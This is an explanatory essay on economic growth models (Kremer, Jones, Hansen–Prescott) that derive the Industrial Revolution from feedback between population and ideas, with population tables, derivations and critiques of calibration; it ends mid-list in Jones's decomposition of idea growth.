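# Growth models that derive the Industrial Revolution from the feedback between population and ideas

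## The record of population and income, and the parts the models share

The Industrial Revolution, which began in England in the eighteenth century, was the change from an economy in which income per person hardly moved over centuries to one in which it keeps rising. Many historians look for causes peculiar to England. Several economists have instead built mathematical models in which people live near subsistence for thousands of years, slowly add to a stock of ideas, and then enter sustained growth.

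Most of these models rest on a feedback in which a larger population finds more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) has the simplest version. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) simulates a richer one, in which rewards for inventors also matter. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott left the growth of ideas unexplained and asked when firms would switch to a technology that needs no land. Oded Galor and David Weil made schooling and smaller families part of the transition to sustained growth. The four models differ a good deal, but they are meant to explain the same facts and share several equations.

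### People and incomes since prehistory

World population grew from about 125,000 a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. Kremer's series starts that early because *Homo erectus* was already inventing tools. Each growth rate below is the average from the date shown to the next date in Kremer's longer list.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
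| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | |

Population would take about 233,000 years to double at the first rate in the table, and 34 years at the rate of the 1960s. Growth had setbacks (the Black Death, the wars and the Ming collapse of the early seventeenth century), and the rate has fallen since the 1960s. Still, over most of the record the percentage growth rate rose as population rose, rather than staying constant.

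The figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Many later figures come from a 1978 atlas. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that most of the atlas's country estimates for the years before 1500 are little more than guesses. Economists dispute how much that matters for the models.

Income per person has a very different history. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, put average world income at roughly $400 in AD 1, $500 in 1500, $700 in 1800 and $6,100 in 2000, in 1990 dollars. Income less than doubled over the first eighteen centuries, then rose more than eightfold in the next two. In De Long's preferred series, which adds a somewhat arbitrary allowance for goods that did not exist in 1800, the rise since 1800 is more than thirtyfold. De Long inferred incomes before 1820 from population growth,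 using the relation between the two that held from 1820 to the Second World War. These early estimates therefore depend on the link between income and population that the models also assume, so they cannot count as evidence for it.

Better evidence comes from countries where historians have reconstructed output directly. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) covers 13 countries whose income estimates reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. It shows that some places grew before 1820, but the world economy accelerated only afterwards. Average world income was about 13.7 times as high in 2020 as in 1820. *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) reports no clear trend in England's income per person from the end of the Black Death to 1650. Both population and income per person tripled between 1650 and 1850,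 and income per person then grew about tenfold by 2016, at 1.4% a year.

Income per person was roughly flat until about 1800 for the world as a whole, but that description is less accurate for north-western Europe. In *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) agree that sustained growth is recent, but they use annual figures for six European countries to reject the claim that living standards did not grow in the long run before the Industrial Revolution. A model that holds income exactly constant until the takeoff (the change from near-constant income per person to sustained growth) therefore simplifies the European record.

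### Why better technology brought more people

The first shared part is a rule for output:

Y = A N^β

Y is total output, A the stock of ideas and N the population, which also serves as the workforce. Land is in the rule too, but since nobody can make more of it, the models set its quantity to 1 and it drops out of sight. What remains of it is the exponent β, which is below 1. With β = 2/3, doubling the number of people on the same land raises output by only 59%, because the newcomers work poorer soil or crowd the good soil. The remainder, 1−β, is the land share, and it measures how strongly crowding lowers output per person. (Letters vary from paper to paper: Kremer writes p for N and α for β. One set replaces them all here.)

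Dividing by N gives income per person:

y = A / N^(1−β)

Ideas raise it and people lower it.

The second shared part is that population responds to income. Above some threshold income, more children survive and population grows; below it, population shrinks. In a Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, who described the mechanism in 1798, any rise in income per person makes population grow until income falls back. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, offer a very simple version. Each adult spends a fixed fraction of income on children, and each child costs a fixed amount to raise. Population holds steady when every adult raises exactly one surviving child, which happens when income equals the cost of a child divided by the fraction spent on children. This income does not depend on A, so better technology cannot change the income at which the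 economy settles.

It changes the number of people instead. Suppose income starts at its resting level of 100, β is 2/3, and A doubles:

- Before anyone has had time to respond, income is 200.
- Once population has doubled, income is down to 159.
- Once population has quadrupled, it is 126.
- When population reaches eight times its old size, income is 100 again, and growth stops.

In symbols, the population that a given A supports at resting income ȳ is

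N = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−β))

With β = 2/3 the exponent is 3, and 2³ = 8. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of the land share because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half of the crop and even very poor economies do some work besides farming. A land share of one quarter raises the multiple to 16, and one tenth, a value Kremer considers for an economy that also uses capital, raises it to 1,024. With a smaller land share, crowding lowers income less, so population must grow more before it cancels an improvement.

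The Black Death is the obvious historical check, because it changed N suddenly for reasons unrelated to farming methods. Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020) reports that England's population fell from 4.8 to 2.6 million in the three years after 1348, and that income per person rose from around £800 a year before the plague to over £1,000 within five years and close to £1,200 by the end of the century. Income rose, as the formula requires, but by more than it predicts. With β = 2/3, a fall from 4.8 to 2.6 million should raise income by 23%, and even a full halving would raise it by only 26%, while the actual rise was almost 50%. Either crowding lowered income in medieval England more than a land share of one third implies, or something besides population changed.

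In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used real wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages rose as the plagues halved the population and fell as it recovered, and by 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. They conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

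They also find that population responded very weakly to income. A doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, so half the effect of a plague remained after more than a century. Income therefore falls back only over centuries, and a few generations of good luck could leave people well above the resting level for a long while. The result also depends on how income is measured. England kept most of its gain from the plague while its population recovered when income is measured by output per person rather than by building workers' wages.

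Ashraf and Galor looked for the same pattern across countries. If the mechanism held, places with better technology or better land should have been more crowded but no richer. Since a dense population might itself produce better technology, they needed a cause of technological differences that did not depend on population. They used the date at which a region took up farming and, as a source of differences in that date, the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that lived there in prehistory. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500, they found that better technology and better land went with significantly denser populations, while the effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result fits the theory well, but Guinnane's objections to the early population figures apply fully to it.

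### Where ideas come from

Malthus's mechanism alone makes population jump after each invention and then stop growing, but it doesn't explain why A should grow. The third part the models share is that ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Unlike a field, which can feed only so many people, a method of rotating crops can be used on every field in the country at once, and discovering it takes no more effort than if only one village used it.

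A large population can be an advantage, despite crowding, because everyone can share each invention. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, ten times the people make ten times the inventions. Populous countries need not be rich, however, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology developed largely elsewhere. Kremer and Jones work with world totals because A depends on the population of the whole area in which ideas travel, however slowly.

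The fourth part, the idea production function, turns this into an equation:

new ideas per period = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of people looking for ideas, and the constant δ measures how productive each of them is. In Kremer's model everyone looks for ideas, so R = N, while Jones lets the fraction of people who do so vary.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the output of new ideas rises with the number of people searching for them. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because many of them duplicate each other's work. λ can also exceed 1 if people in close contact each achieve more. Kremer cites the economist Simon Kuznets, who saw the concentration of invention in cities as a sign of this.

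The exponent φ (phi) governs the effect of what people already know. A positive φ means that old ideas help in finding new ones, and a negative φ means that the easy discoveries are gone and the rest are harder. It helps to divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is 1, the denominator disappears, and a fixed number of researchers keeps raising A at the same percentage rate. When φ is 0, each researcher adds a fixed amount to A, so every doubling of A halves A's growth rate unless the number of researchers grows to make up for it.

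Together, these parts form a feedback loop in which a larger N finds more ideas, a higher A supports a larger N, and the larger N searches for ideas again. Whether each round is faster than the last depends on a condition linking λ, φ and the land share, which Kremer's model brings out. The loop also needs some way to end, because if population always absorbed every gain, new ideas would keep increasing population without raising income per person. Most of the models therefore include a demographic transition, the fall in death rates and later in birth rates that ends the link from higher income to more people.

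### Setting the models against history

The main models cover very different periods. Kremer's data run from 1,000,000 BC to 1990. Jones's simulation starts in 25,000 BC, with 3.34 million people, and moves in steps of 25 years. Jones took the population figures from Kremer with two small changes to fit the 25-year steps, treating AD 1 as the year 0 and using the 1990 population for 2000. Because the two models rely on the same data, agreement between them adds little support. Studies of England begin much later, when the records are better. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, ran the Hansen and Prescott model on England from 1245 to 1845, also in 25-year steps.

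Running such a model requires numerical values for its parameters. Calibration means choosing those values from outside evidence, or so that the model matches certain chosen facts. Hansen and colleagues did both. They gave labour a share of 0.65 in the old, land-using technology, capital 0.1 and land 0.25. They took their rule for population growth from modern data on countries at different income levels. Under this rule, population growth rises with living standards until these reach twice the Malthusian level, then declines, reaching zero at 18 times that level. They tried several values for the resting level of income and kept the one that best fitted English incomes before 1745, so a good fit to those incomes is partly a result of that choice. A match to facts that were not used in calibration is stronger evidence for a model.

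Once the model's numbers are set, a modeller can change one input and run the model again, which is called a counterfactual run. In their main run, Hansen and colleagues cut population growth sharply between 1295 and 1445 to represent the plagues. When they removed the plagues and changed nothing else, the model's population rose to as much as three times its actual level between 1345 and 1645, and income per person was well below what the English really had. This isolates the effect of the plagues within the model, but the result is only as reliable as the model's other parts.

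Their work also shows how a modeller can choose the date of a takeoff in advance. A takeoff is endogenous when the model's own dynamics produce it. In the Hansen and Prescott model, firms start using the second, landless technology once its total factor productivity (TFP, the output that the quantities of labour, land and capital do not account for) is high enough to make it profitable. The model determines the firms' choice but not the productivity series behind it. Hansen and colleagues had no data on the new technology before it came into use, so they built the series to make adoption begin in 1745, with a value of 25 in that year, the smallest whole number that would trigger adoption. England's industrialisation in 1745 in their main run is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

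Kremer and Jones use no such series, because in their models the stock of ideas, A, grows out of the population, N. That makes the acceleration endogenous, but not necessarily its date. The constant δ sets how fast ideas accumulate, so choosing δ to match the population record builds much of the acceleration's timing into the model.

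## Kremer's model, in which more people and more ideas are enough

The choice of δ changes when growth accelerates, but the acceleration comes from the loop between population and ideas. The demographer Ronald Lee modelled that loop in 1988, five years before Kremer. Lee combined Malthus's claim that technology limits population with the economist Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces people to adopt new techniques. In Lee's equations, each doubling of population adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the solutions are double exponentials, which grow faster and faster but stay finite at every date. Kremer kept the loop but dropped Boserup's reason for it. If hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, yet over most of history income and the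 pace of invention rose together. In Kremer's version, a larger population produces more ideas simply because it contains more potential inventors.

### The simple model

Kremer's simple model can be solved in four lines because it makes two strong assumptions. Population adjusts instantly to the number of people that technology can support at the resting income ȳ, and λ and φ both equal 1.

1. Technology fixes population: N = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−β))
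2. Since ȳ never changes, population grows 1/(1−β) times as fast as technology: growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1−β)
3. Technology grows in proportion to the number of people: growth rate of A = δN
4. Line 3 put into line 2 gives: growth rate of N = δN / (1−β)

With β = 2/3, population grows at the rate 3δN, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Few other population models have this property. Animals with unlimited food multiply at a constant percentage rate, and animals with limited food multiply more slowly as their numbers rise. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, human numbers would also grow at a constant percentage rate. Kremer's regressions on world population support the proportionality in line 4 for most of the record.

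### Why the equation reaches infinity

Multiplying both sides of line 4 by N gives the number of people added each year:

dN/dt = cN², where c = δ / (1−β)

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(dN/dt)/N², which is simply −c, so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Starting from a population N₀,

1/N = 1/N₀ − ct, and so N = N₀ / (1 − cN₀t)

The denominator reaches zero and population becomes infinite when t = 1/(cN₀). Since cN₀ is the initial growth rate, a population that starts out growing at 0.1% a year would become infinite in 1,000 years. Its first doubling would take 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into the 1,000 years. The doublings get shorter because the growth rate rises with population, which makes the growth hyperbolic. At a constant 0.1% a year, every doubling would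 take 693 years.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses the same method as a test, plotting 1/N against time to see whether it falls in a straight line. From about 1800 to 2000 it very nearly did. (In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extended a similar curve to infinity in 2026.) But the line after about 1700 is some four times as steep as the one just before it, whereas a single constant c would give only one slope. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Kremer allowed for something similar, suggesting that research productivity may have risen around 1800 or that a group of related inventions arrived together. The feedback between population and ideas can explain why growth sped up both before and after the change in slope, but the change itself needs a further cause.

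Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the same mathematics for AI systems that help to build their successors. If a quantity A grows at the rate A log A, it follows a double exponential and never becomes infinite. If the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. A small change in the form of the equation therefore determines whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date, and rough estimates of ancient populations probably cannot show which form is right.

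Ord also shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If that time is fixed, no gain per trip is large enough. Each trip round Kremer's loop includes raising children, which takes decades, so the simple equation has to fail before its final date.

### The feedback condition

Charles Jones objected in 1992 that setting φ to 1 was arbitrary, and that it fitted the decades after the Second World War badly. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, so the growth rate of technology should have doubled too, but TFP growth stayed constant or fell. Kremer accepted the more general rule for producing ideas:

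growth rate of A = δN^λ / A^(1−φ)

To see what this does to population, replace A with the level of technology that N people need at resting income, which is A = ȳN^(1−β). Dividing by 1−β, as before, then gives

growth rate of N = [δȳ^(φ−1) / (1−β)] × N^(λ − (1−β)(1−φ))

Everything in the square brackets is constant, so the exponent on N decides how growth behaves. Its first term, λ, is the gain from having more people to look for ideas. The second term is a drag. An economy with 1% more people must already have (1−β)% more technology, and each extra 1% of technology lowers its own growth rate by (1−φ)%. Population growth accelerates only if the gain is larger than the drag:

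λ > (1−β)(1−φ)

When this feedback condition holds, population approaches infinity at a finite date, and the time left equals 1 divided by the product of the exponent and the current growth rate. When the two sides are equal, population grows at a constant percentage rate. When the drag is larger, population keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

In *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, Groth (2014) reaches the same result by tracking ideas instead of people, with λ set to 1. With a land share of one third, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people, who produce 3% more new ideas a year. The better technology also changes the output of ideas directly, by φ%. The growth rate of A rises if these two effects add up to more than 1%, which requires φ to be above −2. Growth can therefore accelerate even if old ideas make new ones much harder to find.

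The table shows how different values work out when the land share is one third.

| λ | φ | Exponent on N | Effect of doubling population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Doubles |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | Rises by 59% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 | Rises by 12% |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | No change |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1/6 | Falls by 11% |

A smaller land share makes the condition easier to meet. With a land share of one tenth, λ = 1 and φ = 0 give an exponent of 0.9, close to the simple model. Roodman notes that work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American research from 1930 to 2015 implies a φ of about −2.1. With that φ and a λ of 1, the feedback condition narrowly fails if the land share is one third, but holds comfortably if it is one tenth. Applying a modern American estimate to the Bronze Age is a stretch, but the condition can't be taken for granted.

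### Finding values for λ and φ

Kremer could not separate λ from φ using the population record alone, because many pairs of values give the same exponent. Following a suggestion from the economist Robert Lucas, he added a second equation from the modern period.

The modern equation describes steady growth. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the top and bottom of δN^λ / A^(1−φ) grow equally fast. If population grows at the rate n, that means

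growth rate of A = λn / (1−φ)

Kremer put TFP growth at 2% a year, and population growth in the economies with productive researchers at 1%. This gives λ = 2(1−φ).

The historical equation comes from the finding that the population growth rate has been roughly proportional to the size of the population, so the exponent on population is about 1. With β = 2/3, this gives λ = 1 + (1−φ)/3.

Setting the two expressions for λ equal leaves (5/3)(1−φ) = 1. Hence 1−φ = 3/5, φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

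The value of φ means that past ideas help people find new ones, but not enough to keep technology growing at a constant rate with a fixed number of researchers. More surprisingly, the value of λ implies that doubling the number of people multiplies the output of ideas by 2.3, so contact between inventors must more than make up for duplicated work. According to Ord, the later literature that builds on Jones usually takes λ to be at most 1.

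Both numbers also depend heavily on the inputs. If TFP growth were 1% instead of 2%, the same steps would give φ = −1/2 and λ = 3/2. Kremer's estimates of the historical exponent run from about 0.9 to 1.4, which would put λ between 1.1 and 1.7. The method assumes that the modern economy is in a steady state and that λ and φ have not changed since prehistory. The conclusion that λ is about 1 or more holds despite most of these problems. φ cannot be much above 1, for reasons given next, so a historical exponent near 1 requires the output of ideas to rise at least roughly in proportion to population.

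### Could ideas have accelerated without more people?

An exponent of 1 is also possible when λ is 0, meaning population has no effect on invention. The rest of the exponent, −(1−β)(1−φ), must then equal 1, which requires φ = 4 if β = 2/3. Existing knowledge would then speed up invention enough for technology to accelerate on its own, with population merely following. The population record would look the same as if population did affect invention.

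Kremer ruled this out with evidence from the twentieth century. When φ is 4 and λ is 0, the growth rate of A is proportional to A³, so doubling the level of technology makes it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

The argument applies to any φ above 1. The growth rate of technology would then keep rising by larger and larger steps, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, so another century should have raised it by more than 1.5 percentage points, to above 3.5% a year, but it clearly did not.

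A defender of the rival model could reply that φ was about 4 for most of history and has fallen below 1 only recently. Kremer admits that time-series evidence cannot exclude this, but he finds it implausible because discoveries would have become less useful for making further discoveries just as systematic science replaced tinkering. This is a good argument against a model in which knowledge speeds its own growth with a fixed strength, but a weaker one against the possibility that something else, such as better institutions, sped up invention while population was also growing. To address that possibility, Kremer relies on evidence from societies cut off from one another, where the larger ones developed more technology.

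### Why income finally rises

In the simple model, income per person always stays at ȳ, because population grows at once to absorb every improvement in technology. Kremer's full model drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. It makes population growth a function of income, n(y), which is zero at ȳ, rises with income to a peak at y*, and then falls.

Income stays constant only if population grows 1/(1−β) times as fast as technology. With a land share of one third, technology growth of 0.1% a year requires population growth of 0.3%, and an income slightly above the resting income is enough for people to raise that many surviving children. Later, when the population is larger and technology grows at 0.5% a year, population must grow at 1.5%, which requires a higher income. The level at which income would stay constant therefore rises as population grows, and actual income follows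 it.

Eventually, no level of income is high enough for population growth to offset technological growth. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. If that is near the maximum, population growth can offset technological growth of only about 0.7% a year with a land share of one third, and 0.2% with one tenth. Faster technological growth raises income however many children people have. Groth identifies this as the point of takeoff. The simple equation sends technology towards infinity at a finite date, but population cannot keep up for biological reasons, so the equation stops holding well before that date.

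Bouscasse and colleagues found that population in England responded only weakly to income. With the productivity growth they estimate after 1810, population would have had to grow about 15% a decade to keep income from rising.

Once income passes y*, further gains in income reduce population growth, so more of each improvement in technology goes to raising income. Kremer cites several possible reasons: parents give up more pay for the time they spend on children as wages rise, women's wages rise relative to men's, and education becomes more widespread. The model explains why income would reach the level at which births fall, but the fall itself is an assumption that Kremer takes from other theories and from data.

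### The phase diagram

The full model has no exact solution, so Kremer used a phase diagram, which shows how the economy moves from each combination of population and income. Population is on the horizontal axis and income is on the vertical axis.

Population is constant along the horizontal line at ȳ, grows above it, and shrinks below it. Income is constant along a curve where population growth exactly offsets the improvement in technology. This curve meets the horizontal line at zero population and lies above it everywhere else, because at ȳ population is constant while ideas still arrive, so income rises. Income also rises everywhere to the right of the curve, where there are enough inventors, and falls to the left, where there are too few.

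A small, rich population starts to the left of the curve. It grows faster than its technology improves, so income falls until the economy crosses the curve. A population with income below the resting level ȳ shrinks, which leaves more land for each survivor and raises income past ȳ. Both populations end up above the line and to the right of the curve, where population and income rise together and, under the model's equations, continue to do so indefinitely.

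Income cannot settle in that region, short of y*. If it did, population would grow at a constant rate, and under the feedback condition the growing population would make technology grow faster and faster. Technology would then grow faster than population, and income would have to rise. Income can level off only where population growth is zero, which lies beyond y*. In Kremer's model, then, the takeoff comes from any starting point with a population above zero, and the Industrial Revolution is part of one continuous acceleration that needs no separate event to start it.

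The certainty depends on ideas never being lost. Kremer notes that the Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools after rising seas cut them off. Allowing technology to decay in the model could create several steady states and even paths to extinction, though Kremer thought these mattered little for the world as a whole. Roodman simulated a related model in which technology, capital and skills all wear out. With population starting at 1, the economy exploded around 1800 when the other three started at 0.03117, but never escaped poverty when they started at 0.03107.

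What follows the takeoff depends on φ. If φ is below 1 and population growth settles at a constant rate n, income per person grows at

[λ/(1−φ) − (1−β)] × n

With Kremer's values and n at 1%, income per person grows about 1.7% a year. This is a reasonable match for modern rich countries, although Kremer used 2% TFP growth to help choose those values. If n falls to zero, growth in income per person also fades away.

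### Populous countries that invented little

China and India are a difficulty for the model because they had enormous populations but low research productivity when Kremer was writing. Kremer replied that poverty may make people less inventive, and that a larger population can cause poverty.

Suppose each person's chance of inventing something is proportional to y^η, where η measures how strongly income matters. Total invention is then proportional to N × y^η. With technology held constant, y is proportional to N^(−(1−β)), so total invention varies with N^(1−(1−β)η). Extra people reduce it if η is greater than 1/(1−β). With a land share of one third, η must exceed 3, which means that a person with twice the income is more than eight times as likely to invent something. In an economy with capital and a land share of one tenth, η must exceed 7. These values of η are high, but if η is that large,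 a country whose customs favour large families could be both more crowded and less inventive than its neighbours.

This does not apply to world history, where population grew because technology had improved, so income did not fall as population rose. Each person remained about as inventive as before, so more people meant more ideas.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test over periods shorter than millennia. In Lee's model, too, a population increase from outside the feedback loop first lowers income, perhaps for several centuries, and the benefit is very difficult to detect even in population swings lasting 500 years. Eden and Kuruc (2023) weighed the same two forces, crowding and innovation, in a more recent calibration and found that a somewhat larger population would probably raise income per person in the long run.

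Kremer also accepts that economic and political institutions affect how inventive people are, and that these differences may matter more than population over short periods or between countries. His long-run argument requires the differences to be independent of population and to average out. A lasting improvement in the conditions for inventors would raise δ, which the model treats as a constant, rather than average out.

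## Jones's simulation from 25,000 BC, in which rewards for inventors also matter

In Charles Jones's model, only some people look for ideas, and their number depends on a separate variable, the share of the economy's output that goes to them. The model also derives the link between income and population growth from parents' choices, whereas Kremer assumed it.

In the 1999 working paper, Jones called the rise in the share of output paid to inventors "the single most important factor" in the transition to modern growth. In the version published in 2001, he added "arguably". The qualification was needed because the ranking depends on the value of λ, which cannot be determined from the population record.

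### Why births rise with the wage and then fall

Each adult in the model divides time between working and raising children. Working for a fraction ℓ of the time at a wage w pays for consumption c = wℓ. The remaining time produces b = α(1−ℓ) children, where α is the number of children an adult could raise by doing nothing else. Adults choose ℓ to get the most satisfaction, u, from the two together:

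u = (1−μ)(c − c̄)^(1−γ) / (1−γ) + μ(b − b̄)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

The constant c̄ is subsistence consumption, and people get satisfaction only from consumption above it. The constant b̄ is the minimum level of births, and μ is the weight people put on children. The exponents γ and ρ set how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption and extra children declines.

An adult who moves a little time from work to children gives up w of consumption per unit of time and gains α children. At the best division of time the loss just equals the gain, which gives

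(b − b̄)^ρ = [αμ / (1−μ)] × (c − c̄)^γ / w

Everything in the square brackets is constant, so births rise when (c − c̄)^γ grows faster than the wage and fall when it grows more slowly. A higher wage makes people better off, so they want more children, but they also lose more pay for each hour they spend with a child.

If γ is 0.8, for example, and consumption is 10% above subsistence, a 1% rise in the wage and in consumption raises the surplus over subsistence by 11% and (c − c̄)^γ by almost 9%. This far exceeds the 1% rise in the cost of time, so people have more children. At 20 times subsistence, the same rise adds only 1.05% to the surplus and 0.84% to (c − c̄)^γ, which is less than the rise in the cost of time, so people have fewer children. Births peak when consumption equals c̄/(1−γ), which here is five times subsistence. If γ were 1 or more, births would never fall as wages rose.

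The death rate in the model also depends on consumption. It is very high near subsistence and falls as people become better off. The Malthusian economy settles at the income where births equal deaths, which is somewhat above c̄. Deaths are still falling when births reach their maximum, so population growth peaks at a higher income than births do. Beyond that peak, population growth slows as income rises, and the population eventually levels off.

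The model keeps tastes constant, so in its account of the demographic transition only the wage can bring births down. This means that a poor country in the model cannot have small families.

### The innovation share

Output depends on ideas and on the labour L that produces goods, with the quantity of land again set to 1:

Y = A^σ L^β

The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. It equals 1 in both Kremer's rule and Jones's baseline. New ideas still come from the idea production function δ × R^λ × A^φ, but R now counts only the people who spend their working time looking for ideas.

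The innovation share π fixes R. Inventors as a group receive πY and everyone else receives (1−π)Y. People can move freely between the two occupations, and they keep moving until both pay the same wage:

πY / R = (1−π)Y / L

R is therefore the fraction π of all labour. If inventors receive 1% of output, 1% of the workforce looks for ideas. Jones interprets π as a measure of institutions that promote innovation, such as property rights. It would be high if inventions were perfectly protected and close to zero if anyone could copy them without paying. The model takes π as given in each period and does not explain why it changes.

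A higher π moves people from producing goods to looking for ideas, but the loss of production is small at the values involved. Raising the share of labour that looks for ideas from 0.5% to 5% takes less than a twentieth of the workforce out of production and, with λ at 3/4, multiplies the flow of new ideas by 5.6.

### The growth exponent

Once births and deaths have settled down and π is constant, Kremer's formula for growth after the takeoff applies here too, with σ added. If population grows at the rate n,

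growth rate of income per person = θn, where θ = λσ/(1−φ) − (1−β)

With σ = 1, θ is above zero exactly when the feedback condition holds. Jones's baseline has λ = 3/4, φ = 1/2 and β = 2/3, so

θ = 0.75/0.5 − 1/3 = 1.17

In the long run, income per person therefore grows by 1.17% for each 1% of population growth. This rate does not depend on the innovation share, π. A permanent rise in π speeds up growth for a while and leaves income permanently higher, but the growth rate gradually returns to θn.

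A rise in π matters more before the takeoff, because the extra ideas support more people, who find further ideas. How strongly growth accelerates through this loop depends on the exponent on N derived for Kremer's model, λ − (1−β)(1−φ). This exponent is 0.58 at Jones's values, so doubling the population raises its growth rate by only 50%, whereas Kremer's regressions imply that the growth rate roughly doubles.

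In Jones's data, population rose from 3.34 million in 25,000 BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, or 0.0012% a year. Just after 1800, population was about 270 times as large and growing at 0.58% a year, nearly 500 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.58, a population 270 times as large grows only 26 times as fast. That leaves a factor of about 18 that population size cannot explain, though this check is rough because the formula assumes that population adjusts at once. In a model with these parameters, something besides population has to make people more inventive over time, and π is the variable that can do so.

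### A run with constant institutions

Jones first ran the model with π, the share of output that goes to inventors, fixed at 0.005. Income per person still stays low for thousands of years and then begins sustained growth, even though no institution has improved. As in Kremer's model, the feedback between population and ideas is enough to end stagnation.

The run fits the population record badly, however. The simulated population is too large and levels off only after passing 400 billion, roughly 50 times today's population. A share of half a percent is much too high for prehistory, when actual population grew extremely slowly, and too low for the twentieth century. Income starts to rise for good only when ideas grow too fast for population to keep up, and with few researchers per million people, that requires a much larger population.

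So with a constant π, the simulation reproduces the general pattern but doesn't match the numbers. A larger λ would improve the fit, because the feedback loop would accelerate more strongly without a change in π. Jones instead kept λ at 3/4 and let π change.

### Solving backwards for π

The main simulation starts from the population record and works back to the inputs that would have produced it. In outline, the steps for each period are these:

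1. The recorded populations at the beginning and end give the growth rate.
2. Births minus deaths must equal that growth rate. Since both depend on the wage, this gives the wage.
3. The wage and the number of workers give the productivity the economy must have had.
4. The right productivity can come from the stock of ideas, which depends on π in earlier periods, or from a shock that raises or lowers output for reasons unconnected with ideas. Jones solved for values of both.

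The simulated population then matches the recorded population exactly, but this doesn't test the model, because a procedure that can choose a free value for every observation could match nearly any population history, including an invented one. Any error in the early population figures would also distort the values of π or the shocks.

The procedure has to be tested against data it was not fitted to. Income per person is the natural choice, but De Long's early figures can't be used because they were inferred from population growth. English wages are independent evidence, and they show how the method can go wrong for the Black Death, since deaths in the model depend only on consumption. If π and productivity are the only inputs free to vary, the model can produce a fall in population only through low productivity and low wages, but English incomes rose after the plague.

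The values of π for the last five centuries can also be compared with history. Mokyr and Voth (2009) describe these values in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, a survey of growth models from the point of view of economic historians. The values below for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries follow from the ratios in that survey, and the growth rates come from the population series that Jones used.

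| Century | π (% of output) | World population growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 16th | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 17th | 0 | 0.11 |
| 18th | about 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 19th | about 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 20th | 5 | 1.3 (to 1990) |

Mokyr and Voth accept that the series gets the broad rise of organised research right, but they call its history over shorter periods "bizarre". Taken literally, the series implies that nobody in the world was looking for ideas in the seventeenth century. Yet England's parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies in 1624. Pollock explains in *The Importance of Patents for Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* that this law became the basis of the modern patent system by allowing 14-year monopolies for new inventions. The crown kept granting patents to its friends long afterwards. Still, if π measured the legal protection of inventors, it should not have dropped to zero.

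The population column suggests why. World population did not grow in the war-torn years from 1600 to 1650. The model has no wars, and in it slow population growth implies stagnant productivity, which the procedure attributes to a lack of inventors. The halving of π in the nineteenth century is equally hard to match with events, since Mokyr and Voth find that ties between scientists and manufacturers grew steadily closer after 1750.

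### Dividing the credit for new ideas

With a full set of values for π, N and A, one can ask what made ideas arrive faster. In the main simulation the number of new ideas per year rose roughly 110,000-fold between prehistory and the twentieth century. Jones split the increase into the three things that feed the idea production function:

- a factor of about 108 from larger population
- a factor of about 245 from a higher π
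- a factor of about 4 from the larger stock of past ideas

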